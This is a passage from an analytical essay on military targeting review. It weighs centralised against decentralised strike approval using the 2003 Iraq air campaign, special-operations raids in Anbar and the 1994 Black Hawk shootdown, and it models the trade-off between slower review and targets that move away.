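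This is encouraging, but it is hard to know how much of the result came from slowness. The British also had stricter rules of engagement, which may have ruled out the riskiest strikes however long the review took. The shift leaders may also have been unusually good. Ritchie says the American air commander gave British officers senior posts because of their experience and the trust built over a decade of joint operations. Both nationalities already had one important check. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003) reported during the war that the centre's team had to estimate the danger to civilians before any strike.

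Chance could also explain the British officers' clean record. Suppose there were three serious mistakes in the whole campaign, and British officers led half of the shifts. If they were just as careful as the Americans, there would still be a 12.5% chance that all three mistakes fell on American shifts. If they led a third of the shifts, the chance would be about 30%. Artificial Bureaucracy doesn't give the number of mistakes on American shifts, so readers cannot do this calculation with real numbers.

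Fyfe's time in the centre makes the description of how the two groups behaved more believable. It helps less with explaining the outcomes, because somebody who liked the British approach might remember mainly the nights when it worked. The study also covers only a small part of the air war. Most attack aircraft flew to an assigned box on the map, where a ground controller or the pilot found the targets. The operations centre had handed many of its usual checks, including the choice of weapon, to aircrews.

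The RAF drew almost the opposite lesson from the campaign. Ritchie reports that the Americans' progress with time-sensitive targets led to recommendations that the RAF approve strikes on fleeting, high-priority targets faster. Fyfe and the RAF's reviewers could both be right if the faster shifts hit more launchers and the slower ones made fewer mistakes.

Fyfe's evidence, strong or weak, does not support decentralisation, because the British officers were running a central headquarters. If they improved it, they did so by taking more time.

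British officials interviewed for a study summarised by Ceasefire (2026), a civilian-rights group, said the UK is still more cautious than many allies. They pointed to strict target selection, long surveillance and the compulsory involvement of legal and policy advisers. But people tend to think well of their own procedures, and UK Defence Journal notes that the Ministry of Defence recently pointed out weaknesses in its own policies on civilian harm.

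### Two hundred raids without a central picture

Jon Lindsay, whose account of the Belgrade bombing described how reviews can echo one another, later served with a special operations task force in Anbar province, in western Iraq. The force had about 400 people and was built around Navy SEALs. *Target Practice* (Lindsay 2017) describes more than 200 raids over six months in 2007 and 2008, in which the force captured over 300 people.

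In principle, this setting suited mission command. The task force had its own chain of command and could choose its own missions, on the theory that commanders on the spot would judge best within their headquarters' intent. By then al-Qaeda had largely lost its hold on the province, and the 30,000 Marines responsible for Anbar were concentrating on security and reconstruction, while the SEALs mostly kept raiding.

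The analysts had no single central picture that could mislead everyone at once. They kept their own diagrams, slides and spreadsheets, and one filed sheep under "person" to track animals that a shepherd was using to smuggle weapons. The file server held over a million files, and about half of the new ones each day were duplicates. As people copied reports, they often lost track of where the information had come from. The spreadsheet that tracked missions did not include the target's name, so it was hard to find out how often raids had caught the intended person.

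The force's three subordinate units had no shared database, but they all strongly preferred raids. Because of this shared bias, dispersal alone did not make them err in different ways and so check one another. Whenever the data system broke down, people repaired the parts that helped them find someone to capture and let information about local politics drop out. Lindsay calls this amplification, although what grew was a preference rather than a small factual mistake.

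Lindsay does cite one case, from Afghanistan, in which a factual mistake grew. A special operations unit mistook a local political figure's name for an insurgent's pseudonym, followed telephone intercepts to an election convoy and attacked it.

Headquarters in Anbar was a weak check on missions, partly because the units tended to submit their plans at the last minute, which left little time to object. One legal officer looked for reasons to refuse missions, but the next looked for ways to approve them. Marine battalions that could not get permission for a raid from their own superiors sometimes passed the target to the SEALs, who had different superiors. As in Sah and Stiglitz's model, more bad proposals get through when either office can approve them alone. Anyone who proposes dispersing authority needs to say whether one office can approve what another has refused.

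Lindsay was in charge of "tribal engagement", the main alternative to raiding, and acknowledges that this affected the study's point of view. The study describes one unit, and Lindsay could not measure how the raids affected politics in Anbar. There was no friendly fire disaster or obvious civilian casualty incident during those six months, which Lindsay thinks may have been partly luck. But the study does show well how little a dispersed unit may learn about its own mistakes. Lindsay suggests that drone strikes may be easier to oversee than raids, because remote crews have to work with digital records that many other people can inspect.

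### The Black Hawks

The actions of separate units can also harm a force that has a central picture of events. On April 14, 1994, two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Controllers on an American radar aircraft overhead were responsible for both the helicopters and the fighters. Perrow had already established his theory by then, and he later discussed the accident as a military example.

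Scott Snook's book on the accident attributes it to "practical drift". Written procedures fit no unit's work perfectly, so each unit gradually adapts them. The helicopter crews habitually stayed on the radio frequency and identification code meant for flights outside the patrolled zone, while the fighters inside the zone used different ones. As a result, the crews did not hear the fighters, and their helicopters gave the wrong electronic reply. The fighter pilots then flew past and mistook the helicopters for Soviet-built Hinds, which Iraq had.

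Each adaptation was harmless as long as the helicopters and fighters didn't meet. When they did, each side assumed that the other was following the common rules. This is a difficult case for mission command, which depends on letting units adapt, because even a unit that can safely choose its own route to a hill has to use the same method as other units to show that it is friendly.

The accident also supports slower review. The helicopters were flying low and slowly and had attacked nobody, so the fighters would have lost little by questioning the radar aircraft for a few more minutes.

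### The price of delay

Some targets do not wait. Suppose that moving targets stay in place for an average of 30 minutes and are equally likely to leave at any moment. A share of e^(−t/30) is then still there after t minutes. A force considers 100 strikes, of which 5 are mistakes, and can either approve them all in 10 minutes or take 30 minutes and catch 60% of the mistakes:

| | Sound strikes that find their target | Mistaken strikes that find theirs |
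|---|---|---|
| Approval in 10 minutes | 68 of 95 | 3.6 of 5 |
| Review for 30 minutes | 35 of 95 | 0.7 of 5 |

The longer review prevents about 3 mistaken strikes but also loses 33 sound ones, so it is worthwhile if a mistaken strike is more than about twelve times as bad as a missed target. Many people would accept that judgement when the target is a lone truck, but not when it is a launcher about to fire on a city.

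If all 100 targets were buildings, as the embassy in Belgrade and the school in Minab were, the same review would prevent 3 mistaken strikes without losing any targets, because buildings don't move. But the people and equipment inside can leave. In 2003 the coalition removed some headquarters and barracks from its opening attack after the ground invasion began early. Ritchie thinks most of them were probably empty by the time aircraft struck them.

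Missile defence leaves the least time for review. A Scud travels about 1.7 kilometres a second, so it covers about 100 kilometres during a one-minute review. When the US Air Force took away the Patriot crews' authority to fire without permission in 2003, it prevented further mistakes largely by giving up the defence. With such weapons, a force has to deliberate beforehand, when it sets the rules for firing and decides which aircraft may fly where.

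Delegation does not always save time, either. In 2003 the air operations centre passed the job of assigning aircraft to targets to an Army corps and a Marine force. The Marines coped fairly well, but the Army's control centre could not handle all the aircraft it received, and some aircraft flew beyond the range of its radios as the corps raced north. Many aircraft returned to base still carrying their bombs.

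### Central data and the right to refuse

Mixed designs are meant to keep the shared picture while letting people outside the centre decide or refuse. Britain used several in 2003. London set limits on the expected harm to civilians for each category of target. Commanders in the Gulf could approve strikes within those limits but had to refer others upwards. In practice, they made nearly all the decisions themselves.

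British officers could also refuse a target the coalition had assigned to their aircraft, by showing what they called a red card. Ritchie says they used it only a handful of times, usually when there had been no chance to discuss the target beforehand. A rarely used veto may still be valuable, since the Americans knew the British rules and seldom proposed targets that broke them.

Staff at one of the Harrier detachments started a third arrangement. They were tired of aircraft returning with unused bombs, so they worked with a neighbouring Marine cell to find other targets. For fixed sites, they could then clear the estimate of civilian harm with the operations centre before the pilots took off, which kept a central check on targets found locally.

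None of these measures would reliably catch a wrong target record. If a database lists a school as a naval building, the estimate of civilian harm will probably be low, and the strike may fall within the limits for local approval. *The Continued Evolution of Air Force Targeting* (Smith, 2025) describes how US target data are kept in a single electronic repository. An officer with the right to refuse a strike may therefore have only the disputed entry to judge by.

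*Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design* (Silver, Sick and colleagues, 2026), an article by four serving American officers, recommends giving AI tools broad, connected data and letting lower levels make decisions where the mission allows. The officers argue that a commander who alone watches for changes may miss some. Sharing that job used to require more staff and slow everything down, but AI could reduce both problems. In one arrangement they describe, a person and a machine decide independently and then combine their decisions. This would be a useful check if the two had different evidence, but less useful if both relied on the same database. The officers deliberately leave aside how far people should trust these tools and how an enemy might exploit them, both of which affect how easily an error could spread.

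Tollast and colleagues also recommend preparing for decentralised decisions, with legal and ethical safeguards, as Britain builds its Digital Targeting Web, which is meant to connect sensors and weapons across the armed forces so that the forces can strike more moving targets. Ministers and senior officials would still decide on the most sensitive targets. But Tollast and colleagues say connecting any sensor to any weapon remains more of a vision than a reality.

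| Design | What stays central | What is local | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| British approval limits, 2003 | Limits on civilian harm | Approval within the limits | Used in war, without a comparison |
| British red card, 2003 | The coalition's choice of targets | Refusal by an ally | Used in war, a handful of times |
| Harrier detachment, 2003 | Clearance of civilian risk | The search for targets | Used in war, with no error rate |
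| Digital Targeting Web | Connected sensors and data | More strikes by lower levels | In development |
| Silver and colleagues' design | Broad shared data | AI-aided decisions | A proposal |

A right to refuse a strike prevents mistakes only if the people who hold it know enough to recognise them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 target records are wrong, and somebody has fresh, first-hand knowledge of 300 of the sites. If those people can stop a strike and would recognise 80% of the wrong records among their sites, they would prevent about 5 of the 20 mistakes (20 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 4.8). Giving the same right to a thousand more officers who have seen only the records would prevent almost none of the other 15, whereas sending drones to more of the sites would prevent more of them.

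Any other forces that might strike the same site also need to know about a refusal. UK Defence Journal quotes a warning that one country's system may mark a site as dangerous to civilians while an ally's unconnected system lists it as a legitimate target. The Marines and SEALs in Anbar had the same problem within one country's forces. A shared database could help decentralised command here, because one person's objection could block a strike by anyone until somebody has checked the site. The database would need some protection against false objections, since an enemy who could plant them could shield real targets.

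Armed forces could test decentralised command and slower review in an exercise. Organisers could put 20 wrong entries into a shared target database and give some teams a binding right to refuse targets, others a longer review and others neither. They could then count the wrong sites struck, the real targets missed and the minutes spent by each group. This would compare the designs more fairly than any of the campaigns in which they have been used so far.
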